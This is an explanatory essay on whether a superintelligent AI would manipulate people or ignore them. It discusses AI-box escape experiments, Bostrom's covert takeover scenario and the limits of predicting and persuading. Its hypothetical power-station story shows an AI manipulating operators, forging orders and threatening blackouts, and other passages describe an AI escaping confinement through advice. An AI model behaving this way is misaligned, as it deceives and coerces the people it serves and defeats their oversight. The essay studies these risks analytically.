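# Would a Superintelligent AI Manipulate People or Ignore Them?

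## Two views of how a superintelligent AI would treat people

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually an artificial one, that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field of thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word roughly this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers disagree about how such a system would treat people. Some expect it to manipulate them in ways they could not foresee or resist. Others expect it to notice people no more than people notice air or water.

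Suppose that an AI system needs several hundred megawatts of electricity, and that people run the only large power station in reach.

In one scenario, the system already works for the station's operators. It forecasts demand and drafts their maintenance plans, and they come to rely on it because its forecasts are good. Over several months it learns which engineer resents head office and which manager hopes for promotion, and it words and times its advice to suit each of them. The manager then proposes, as his own idea, a dedicated line to the system's data centre. The engineers agree, and nobody at the station could say when they changed their minds.

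In the other version, the system has no plans for the station's operators, good or bad, and never contacts them. It finds a more efficient way to collect energy, and its machines build the plant in a desert while the operators go on serving their town.

Versions of both accounts have been published. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines an AI that tricks people into building it more generators, memory and chips while they believe that the idea is theirs and that the machines serve them. He adds that people are already doing all of this. The essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* also considers an AI's need for energy. It suggests that an AI might seize the electricity infrastructure, but might just as well devise a better way to collect energy, or share the existing supply to avoid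 a long conflict.

### Goals and misalignment

In this debate, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices steer towards, whether or not the system has feelings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had the goal of winning in this sense. The article *Vingean uncertainty* points out that its programmers could not predict its moves but knew that it would try to win.

The electricity in the story is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Electricity is useful both to a system that proves theorems and to one that makes paperclips, so the two camps can argue about the power station without knowing the system's ultimate goal. The operators' goodwill can also be an instrumental goal, and the camps disagree largely about whether it would be.

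A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. It need not be hostile. A system that worked on mastering the game of Go when its makers wanted cancer drugs would be misaligned but might hurt nobody. A system can also manipulate people without being misaligned. Stock observes that understanding how to influence people is central to AI-driven marketing, and a sales system that exploits its customers' weaknesses may be doing just what its owner wants.

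### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and trade

The system in the first telling had several ways to get its line, and they differ in what they do to the operators.

| Kind of influence | How it works | At the power station |
|---|---|---|
| Honest persuasion | Gives true and relevant reasons and leaves the other person to weigh them | The system shows the operators accurate figures on what the new line would earn |
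| Manipulation | Gets round the person's judgement | It makes the request at the end of a night shift, knowing that the tired engineer will agree to anything |
| Deception | Causes a false belief on purpose | It forges an order from head office |
| Coercion | Threatens a harm that makes refusal too costly | It promises to black out the hospital if the operators refuse |
| Trade | Offers something in return | It offers twice the market price |

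Persuasion, unless described as "honest", means changing what someone believes or does by communication, whether fair or unfair. Deception is one means of manipulation, since a person who reasons well from a forged order still does what the forger wanted. Coercion makes a person's options worse and trade makes them better, but both can leave the person's judgement intact.

Writers on AI often confuse manipulation with coercion. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a lay introduction from 2016, describes an AI that takes over the world's computers, including those that target nuclear weapons, and then forces people to bargain with it. The FAQ classifies this as manipulating humans "technologically", but it is coercion. It requires great skill with computers and hardly any insight into people, so evidence that AI systems are poor persuaders would do nothing to rule it out.

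The words "on purpose" in the definition of deception are also hard to apply when the speaker is a machine. The Spectator describes the case of an elderly New Jersey man who left home to visit "Big Sis Billie", a chatbot that had invited him to New York. He fell in the dark while rushing for his train, and died. There was no woman to meet, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot had any purpose in inviting him, and his death does not settle that question.

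Philosophers disagree most about manipulation. Robert Noggle defines it as an attempt to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the standards that the manipulator thinks they ought to meet. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. Marcia Baron also counts open pressure, such as wearing someone down until they give in. Moti Gorin has argued that a person can manipulate using only good reasons, if that person would have used bad ones just as readily had they worked better. On Gorin's view, presenting even the accurate figures in the table might be manipulative. His view is relevant to AI because a system built to bring about some outcome may choose its arguments purely for their effect, and those arguments may happen to be true.

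### Where the manipulation view comes from

People worried that machines would outwit their makers before anyone had explained in detail how that could happen. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers could follow. Yampolskiy (2019) uses the line as the epigraph to a paper on the unpredictability of AI. Later in the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

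*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, turned the worry into an argument about influence. Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, who had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and use their results safely. Vinge described a person locked in a house with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, three years for the prisoner are about a minute and a half for the masters.

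The confined AI in this argument is faster than a human being but no wiser. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind, would be profoundly different. The AI's advice might also be entirely true. It would then deceive nobody, and whether it manipulated anybody would depend on which of the philosophers is right. Vinge also expected that any built-in rules strict enough to make an AI safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind.

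In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, tested whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. A person played the AI over an online chat program and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeepers had been told that the "AI" was a danger to humanity, and it had nothing of value to offer them, so trade can't explain the results. At least two of them still let the AI out, according to The Spectator. These were only a handful of games between people. They are evidence that a determined talker can sometimes persuade a forewarned listener, but they don't establish what a superintelligence could do.

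Bostrom's 2014 book gave the ability a name and a place in a larger scheme. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on taking control of the world:

- intelligence amplification
- strategizing
- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research
- economic productivity

An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage courses of action that suit it. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI need not start with all six superpowers, since one that was strong in AI research might build its own social skills. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares covertly and pretends to be nice before it makes any open move.

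The *Superintelligence FAQ* argues that persuasion is a skill like any other, so a far greater intellect might excel at it, even though people picture AIs as nerds who are brilliant at technology and clueless socially. It cites Hitler as an example of the enormous harm that humans with a gift for manipulation have already done. It also suggests that a pattern of buzzes and hums could leave any listener open to command, though it admits that this sounds "kind of silly". The two suggestions should be considered separately, because people are known to manipulate each other, whereas nobody has found the weakness in the human mind that such sounds would have to exploit.

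### Where the indifference view comes from

The idea that a superior mind would lose interest in people appeared early in fiction. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. The title character is a military supercomputer that becomes more intelligent than its builders and stops working on war because it finds the military's requirements illogical. It lectures on humanity's place in evolution, then falls silent for good.

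The best-known early statement of this view as a forecast is "Singularity and the anthropocentric bias", an essay by Zeljko Svedic that had appeared by May 2015. Svedic, a Croatian technology entrepreneur who described himself as an amateur in philosophy, argued that most conflicts between species are over resources, and that a superintelligence would want different resources from ours. Polar cold is good for cooling, a vacuum for making electronics, and strong, constant sunlight for solar panels, so deserts, ocean depths and deep space would suit it better than the places where people live. Because it would not die, it could also easily spend centuries travelling to another star. Stock makes a similar argument in 2026, that AI does best in a cold vacuum and has no reason to compete with people for a wet planet.

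World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), a blog post responding to coverage of Svedic's essay, identified a gap in his argument. An AI would need a great deal of space and energy, which people now control and might refuse to give up. It might eventually leave people alone, but it would have to deal with them first. The same blog's *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) was less cautious, predicting that an intelligence far greater than ours would most likely find human rules arbitrary or idiotic, tire of its makers and retreat into a virtual universe of its own. This forecast assumes that the machine would feel something very like human boredom and disdain, while Svedic's argument assumes only that its needs would differ from ours.

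*what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* is the most careful version of this view. It grants that an AI may be both powerful and misaligned, then considers how powerful parties with differing goals usually treat others in nature and among human groups. Three patterns recur: cooperation for mutual benefit, as between people and bees; avoidance, as between people and jellyfish; and indifference, as between people and plankton. Catastrophe is rare by comparison. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with them, so the essay concludes there is no reason to expect catastrophe to become more likely. This argument relies heavily on the assumption that relations between animals are a fair guide to relations with a superintelligence.

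### What divides the two views

The indifference view combines two claims, and either can be true without the other. One is that the AI would bypass people, meaning that it would reach its goals without needing anyone's belief, consent or labour. The other is that it would be indifferent to them, meaning that it would give their welfare no weight, positive or negative. The system that persuaded the operators in the first version of the story may have been as indifferent as the one that built in the desert, but it needed the operators. A single AI could also manipulate people at one time and bypass them at another. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator's summary, they think a new superintelligence would probably need people at first and might have to manipulate them.

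Four questions separate the two camps.

Both views predict the behaviour of a mind that is, by definition, smarter than the person making the prediction. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses the title term for cases where an observer cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. Hal Finney had raised a related difficulty on the Extropians email list (1998), which is that if people are to a posthuman mind as insects are to people, any attempt to analyse its behaviour looks hopeless. That would count against confident predictions of indifference as much as confident predictions of manipulation.

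**Could it manipulate people, and how reliably?** The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the one between a person and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

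**Would it gain from manipulating people?** A system may be able to manipulate people but have no use for the results. The answer depends on what people control that the system lacks, whether it could get those things more easily through honest trade, and how long it would be before either of these changed.

**Is being ignored safe?** Svedic assumed that a machine with no hostility toward people would leave them alone. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that an AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources while pursuing some other goal, and wipe out humanity in the process.

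## Why a smarter agent's actions are hard to foresee

Vernor Vinge met this difficulty when he wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily make a character richer or luckier than the author, but giving the character a brilliant plan is harder because the author has to think of it first.

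### Vinge's principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference website about AI safety, applies the same reasoning to machines. It uses the example of Deep Blue:

1. Suppose that an observer could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. The observer could then sit down at a board and make those moves.
3. The observer would therefore play at least as well as Deep Blue.
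4. But the observer plays worse than Deep Blue, so the supposition must be false.

The principle holds only in domains too complicated for perfect play and for observers without a machine's help. It also rules out only exact prediction of every move. A club player can foresee many of Deep Blue's moves, since a program that has just lost its queen will usually take its opponent's queen if it can. But a player who predicted nine moves in ten might still lose every game because of the moves they missed.

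### The same forecasts with opposite results

An observer who can't predict a chess player's moves may still be able to predict the winner. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a comparison. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move. Someone who knows nothing about chess strategy can give each of twenty legal moves 5 percent, and these figures will be accurate in the sense that Deep Blue plays one such move in twenty. A hypothetical second program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

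A small calculation shows how both expectations can be right. Suppose a game contains ten critical positions. In each, three moves look equally good to the observer, but two of them lose. The observer gives each move a probability of one third, so RandomBlue has a (1/3)^10 chance, or 1 in 59,049, of getting through all ten positions. Those probabilities reflect the observer's ignorance of chess, which Deep Blue does not share. If Deep Blue can see which moves are sound, it gets through all ten.

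The observer should also react differently to surprises from the two players. A move that looked unlikely is probably better than the observer thought if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar point about two human chess players, Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player would guess the same moves for both, because he can only guess the move that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about who will win, which the result could show to be wrong. Yudkowsky compares this to a ride to the airport with a friend who is driving in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport, and would be just as confident if the friend had started from another part of town.

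Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's actions while being fairly sure that they will achieve its goal.

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing special about being able to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. Another answered that someone who knew the odds of each bounce could calculate that the ball would reach the hole, whereas knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not reveal that he would win. A third reader gave the better example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will turn on the heating, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature.

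Unpredictable actions can have a predictable result without any great intelligence, as with the thermostat. But an engineer who knew the room's temperature could work out what the thermostat would do next, whereas a weak chess player can see the whole board and still not work out Deep Blue's next move.

Chess ratings put numbers on confidence about the result. In the Elo system, if one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

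E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, a lead of 400 about 0.91, and a lead of 800 about 0.99. The formula contains nothing about moves. As the gap widens, the weaker player typically gets worse at predicting the stronger player's moves and better at predicting the result.

Deep Blue had no such lead over Kasparov. It won their 1997 match 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of university lecture slides. By the formula, that score corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points, and six games are too few to establish even that. A spectator who couldn't predict any of Deep Blue's moves would have had little reason to bet heavily on it in a seventh game. Ratings also depend on past results, and there are none for contests between people and a superintelligence.

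### Actions, means and goals

An observer may be ignorant of an agent's actions, its means or its goal. In the story of the power station, the actions include the exact sentences the system writes to the manager. The means are its general method, such as persuading the operators or building a plant in the desert. The goal is electricity and whatever the system would use it for.

In chess, the rules limit the means and everyone knows the goal, so only the actions are uncertain. The airport passenger is in a similar position. But the disagreement about whether an AI would manipulate people or ignore them is mostly about means. Someone certain that the system would get its electricity still wouldn't know whether it would do so through the operators or without them. Vingean uncertainty therefore doesn't favour either view.

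Predicting the outcome with confidence also requires knowing the agent's goal. A passenger who isn't sure whether the driver is a friend or a kidnapper can't predict the destination, however skilled the driver is. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Developers of current AI systems instead train them by adjusting a vast number of internal settings until the output scores well, so nobody has written down the goals, if any, that the systems end up with.

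Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the problem of predicting AI systems, argue that "just find out what it wants" is therefore no solution. They consider three accounts of what a system's goal might be:

- The goal may be a summary of how the system in fact behaves. Then nobody can use it to predict the behaviour without already knowing the behaviour.
- The goal may be something that the system acquired in training. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to like red floors, in which case it will start painting once somebody gives it paint.
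- The goal may be something that engineers build in directly. This would solve the problem, but they call it a technological fantasy for the systems most likely to become generally intelligent.

The objection to the first account is too hasty, because people can infer a friend's goals from past behaviour and use them to predict future behaviour without reasoning in a circle. The inference is still risky. The robot's behaviour in the maze, for example, fits both goals equally well, and the goals lead to different behaviour only when the circumstances change.

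Some forecasts may not require knowing the agent's ultimate goal, because certain resources are useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence). In a reply to Vinge quoted in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that economic reasoning would make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable. He also suggested working out the future from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence, but this works only if the creators pass those values on to it. Michael Nielsen, also replying to Vinge, recommended using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. None of these broad predictions covers how a superintelligence would treat particular people, such as the staff of a power station.

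### Does Yampolskiy's proof work?

Yampolskiy turned Vinge's argument into a formal proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy claims only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its ultimate goals. He accepts that statistical forecasts could do better than chance.

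The proof doesn't rule out slow prediction by someone who has the source code. A reader of the Arbital article asked whether people could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. In principle they could, and they would get its exact moves. But Deep Blue evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books. A person who evaluated one a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work, and over 1,100 years to reproduce a move that took it three minutes. Unless intelligence has nothing to do with speed, eventually making the same decisions doesn't make the person equally smart. The proof therefore needs to include a time limit, which always exists in practice.

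Developers can get round the time limit by running a copy of an AI system on a second computer and watching what it does, and nothing in the proof prevents this. But the copy will mostly show how the system acts in situations the developers thought of testing, and a system that works in the open world will meet many others.

The proof also doesn't rule out predicting some of the system's actions. Someone who could foresee 99 of its decisions in 100 would still not be as smart as the system, so there would be no contradiction. Safety often depends on such partial predictions. The operators of the power station don't need to know every word the system will write, but they would like to know whether it will ever forge an order from head office. Even if they could predict 99 decisions in 100, the forgery might be the one they miss.

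The difficulty also depends on how detailed the prediction has to be. Anyone can predict that a pocket calculator will give the correct product of two long numbers without knowing what the digits will be. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the broad behaviour of physical processes can be predictable even when no shortcut exists for calculating them in detail.

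Yampolskiy supports his case with results from the theory of computation, such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some particular way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this supports his case less than it seems to. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, either, but engineers can still build reliable calculators because they only need to know about the program they are working on.

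Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a different argument for pessimism. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has deliberated. If there were a simple procedure for predicting whether a system would do harm, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and learn its decision in advance. They conclude that no such procedure can exist. They admit that they can't prove their starting claim from first principles. They also accept that an outsider who knew the whole mechanism might predict the system's decision, though this would take more computation than the system's own deliberation. Because the argument is about certainty, as it stands it doesn't rule out a simple test that is right 99 times in 100, which would be extremely useful.

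### Strategies that an observer can't list

A chess novice can list every legal move but doesn't know which one Deep Blue will choose. Outside chess, an observer often can't list all the options a smarter agent might choose from, a problem called cognitive uncontainability.

A smarter agent's actions are not hard to foresee in simple, closed domains. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements of the board. A person who knows the basic strategies can play perfectly, so even a superintelligence could find no better moves and could only draw against that person.

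The game must also be closed, meaning nothing outside the board can affect the result. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. The example is absurd, but every computer is part of the world, which contains many more options than the board does.

Cognitive uncontainability also has a strong form, in which the agent relies on facts that the observer doesn't know. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an 11th-century household that wants to keep cool. The household would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because its members wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. They would neither foresee this solution nor recognise it as one when they saw it.

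How far this applies to people's minds matters for the manipulation view. Yampolskiy quotes one argument that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and that the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising, so a superintelligence should be able to find more. Another is that people in the 10th century couldn't have anticipated the methods of the 20th, and there is no reason to think the present generation is the first to know all the relevant laws. But some domains are so well understood that no intelligence is likely to find a loophole. Chemists, for example, can be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions.

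Our understanding of psychology is closer to 10th-century physics than to modern chemistry, which is a good reason not to rule out an irresistible method of persuasion. But it isn't evidence that such a method exists, since a poorly understood domain may not contain one.

Yudkowsky notes that an AI less capable than a person may also be unpredictable, simply because it searches among options that people tend to overlook. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be interpreted this way.

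### Humans who serve ants

The airport passenger knows what an airport is, but a much weaker mind might not be able to understand the destination. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, explores this possibility through imaginary memoirs by humans who exist to serve ants. He uses ants because nobody can give a direct example of an option that no human could think of.

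In one memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ant colonies so the humans can spear them at once. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first. The ants would be better off without humans, but they can't object to the farms because they have no concept of a farm.

Other memoirs describe humans under tighter restrictions. In one, the humans may give the ants information but may not act. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. In another, the humans may take only actions an ant could recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the colony. They can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

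The last memoir gives the humans much more freedom. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Engineers then build the spaceships. No ant could have predicted this. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about whether the ants would want it, because an ant able to understand the question would no longer be much like an ant.

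These humans are trying to help, so the memoirs don't describe indifference, and they contain little manipulation. But they do raise a problem for Vingean uncertainty, because being fairly sure that an agent will achieve its goal is of little use to someone who can't understand the goal.

Conitzer doesn't assume that a superintelligence would be to people as people are to ants. People have language and culture, and with an AI's help they might come to understand anything important that it understood. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human brains are already close to the maximum, but he isn't confident in it, and he says quantum physics may already strain human understanding. The analogy is also weak because people, unlike ants, could ask the AI to explain itself, although they might have trouble judging whether the explanation was true.

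### What the agent itself can't foresee

Observers who are fairly sure that a superintelligence will get what it wants are assuming that it can foresee the effects of its own actions, an assumption that does not always hold.

Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, look for tasks on which even unlimited intelligence would gain little. Their main candidates are chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. If the initial measurement error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast is useful for about ten days, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the instruments adds only about ten more days.

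Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system. After about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on local historical records. Better computers and theories can extend this limit a little but can't remove it, because quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurement. A superintelligence could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems, as climate scientists do, though some systems are so irregular that even their statistics change unpredictably.

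Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If the whole brain does too, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a person would respond to a message. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much chaos in the brain affects behaviour.

Several readers of the essay replied that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict everything, because it can steer. An expert pinball player, for example, can't calculate the ball's path far ahead but keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Another reader pointed out that people manipulate each other all the time without precise forecasts. But steering a chaotic system takes repeated intervention. One reader suggested that if a person's mind is chaotic in this way, a retreat into nature might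 be enough to clear it of an AI's influence.

So chaos would seriously hinder a system that sent the station manager one message to get him to do an exact thing a year later. It would hinder the system in the first version of the story much less, because that system worked with the operators every day for months and could correct its mistakes.

Missing information also limits what a superintelligent system could do. Both players in chess can see the whole position, but most of the facts that matter in dealing with people are hidden. No amount of intelligence would let a system deduce from the laws of physics that a particular manager hopes for promotion. It would have to read his letters or talk to him or someone who knew him. This would take time, and its questions might make people suspicious.

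### A proof that surprised the specialists

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system. They addressed 372 open problems and included a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement in theoretical computer science. Experts had not foreseen this work, but people could check it.

The conjecture concerns puzzles made up of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that no efficient method can reliably tell puzzles in which almost all the constraints can be satisfied together from puzzles in which hardly any can, unless a huge class of other hard problems also has efficient solutions. In the rough terms of Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), such problems can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

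The first surprise for the specialists was the timing. Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, thought the first message asking about a proof was a joke, according to Quanta Magazine. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that in January he expected a proof in ten to twenty years.

The method also surprised Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area often rely on a special code for writing down answers, together with a test that honest answers pass and dishonest ones fail. In messages that her husband published, Moshkovitz described the AI's version as a "completely new bizarre code" (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). It was neither of the codes she would have expected, and she still thinks a more natural proof may exist.

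In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched the literature for a precedent for the AI's approach and found none. In 2018, three researchers had suggested making the test more complicated, but they couldn't make the new test work with the rest of a proof. The AI kept the simpler test and changed the random noise it uses. The noise rarely alters an honest answer but exposes dishonest ones. Xie also reports that nobody had asked the AI to prove the conjecture in that session. It took up the conjecture as a step towards answering a related question. The people who gave it the task knew the goal but didn't foresee how the AI would reach it.

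People could trust the result before they understood it, because the AI also produced a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. When the proof came out, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood it. Gasarch points out that people still have to make sure the statement in Lean is the one they meant. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives examples from another OpenAI proof where the prose and the Lean text appear to differ. For the Unique Games Conjecture, the Lean version covers the full statement, and reading that statement is far easier than following the 475 files that prove it.

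Unlike people in the 11th century shown an air conditioner, specialists could recognise the proof as a solution, and they immediately began to figure out how it works, partly by asking other AI systems to explain it. Fortnow (2026) also notes in *Open No More* that the AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. An observer who knew its goal in each case and predicted success because it was brilliant would have been wrong more than 90 percent of the time.

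Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the prover's motives, and software such as Lean can verify it. The manager of the power station has no similar tool for checking the advice he receives.

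## How manipulation works and what limits it

If the manager of the power station can't verify a system's advice, the system has an opportunity to manipulate him, but it takes several more assumptions to conclude that it could get him to do anything.

### From "smarter" to "able to manipulate"

In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Influencing people is a skill that improves with intelligence, so a superintelligence would be much better at it than any person.
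2. People respond to what they see and hear in regular ways that an outsider can learn.
3. Human minds have weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and exploiting them would work far better than any method people now use.
4. A superintelligence would have enough information about people, and enough contact with them, to discover these weaknesses and use them.
5. The people it targeted would not notice in time, or would be unable to resist if they did.

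If all five are true, a superintelligence could get people to do what it wanted by means they could neither foresee nor resist.

The argument depends on the premise about undiscovered weaknesses, though writers seldom state it. If persuasion were like tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, a superintelligence would be about as persuasive as the most persuasive people who have ever lived.

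A more modest argument doesn't depend on hidden weaknesses. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) says that superhuman persuasion doesn't require "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack human thinking as malicious code hijacks a program. Linch has in mind an AI that is substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Such an AI could also hold millions of conversations at once. But this argument doesn't show that nobody could resist, since plenty of people heard Clinton speak and voted against him.

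### Steering with true evidence

An agent can influence people without saying anything false, by choosing which facts they learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much influence this can have on a perfectly rational listener.

The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a judge who wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out, but the judge knows exactly how it works, and the prosecutor must by law report the full result.

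If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he carries out a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. He does best with a test that always flags the guilty and also flags 3/7 of the innocent. In 100 typical cases:

- The test flags all 30 guilty defendants.
- It flags 3/7 of the 70 innocent defendants, which is another 30, and clears the remaining 40.
- Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so a flag puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts.

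She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

The evidence also doesn't help her; only the prosecutor benefits. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases. With the test, she correctly convicts 30 people, correctly acquits 40, and sends 30 innocent people to prison, so she is again right in 70.

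But this manipulation is limited, because the test in the example cannot change the judge's belief on average. Her belief rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and falls to 0 in the other 40 percent, so its average is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The same is true of any test, because a rational listener who expected the evidence to raise her belief on average would already have raised it.

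This gives a formula for the most a persuader can achieve. Suppose a listener starts with belief p, acts only if her belief reaches a higher threshold t, and ends up acting in a fraction q of cases. Those cases contribute at least q × t to her average belief. The average has to equal p, so q can't exceed p/t. For the judge, p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent, so no test could produce more convictions than the prosecutor's. If she required a probability of 0.9, he could get convictions in at most a third of cases.

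Suppose the manager of the power station thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a dedicated line would benefit the town, and would approve it only if he thought the chance was at least 80 percent. Under the model's rules, the system could expect to win his approval at most 0.05/0.8, or about 6 percent, of the time, however intelligent it is. That figure is an average over the cases where the line would benefit the town and the cases where it wouldn't. If it would, good evidence could convince him every time.

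To get even this much, the persuader needs to know the listener's starting belief and threshold. If the prosecutor wrongly thought that the judge would convict at 0.45 and designed his test to raise her belief only that far, she would acquit everyone.

### Where real listeners depart from the model

The formula protects only listeners who know how the speaker produced the evidence, see all the results and draw the right conclusions from them, and few conversations meet all three conditions.

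Hiding results does the most damage. Suppose the prosecutor secretly repeats the test whenever it clears someone and reports a flag as soon as he gets one. If each repeat is independent, convictions rise from 60 to about 77 in 100 with up to two tests per defendant, and to about 96 with up to five. The judge still thinks a flag means a 50 percent chance of guilt, but with up to five tests the true figure is about 31 percent. Every flag he reports really occurred, but he has deceived her about how he obtained it.

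People also make mistakes with evidence that they see in full. One common mistake is to give too little weight to how likely something was beforehand, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The economist David Grether described such mistakes with the formula

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β,

where a rational listener has α = β = 1 and a listener who neglects base rates has α below 1. If the judge had α = 0.5 and β = 1, she would treat the initial odds of 3 to 7 as if they were about 4.6 to 7. The prosecutor could then use a test that flagged 65 percent of the innocent, and she would convict about 76 defendants in 100.

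A listener of this kind discounts her earlier belief again each time she updates it. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that the persuader then gains by releasing the evidence in two steps. The persuader does worse with two steps if the listener gives her earlier belief too much weight, so her stubbornness partly protects her.

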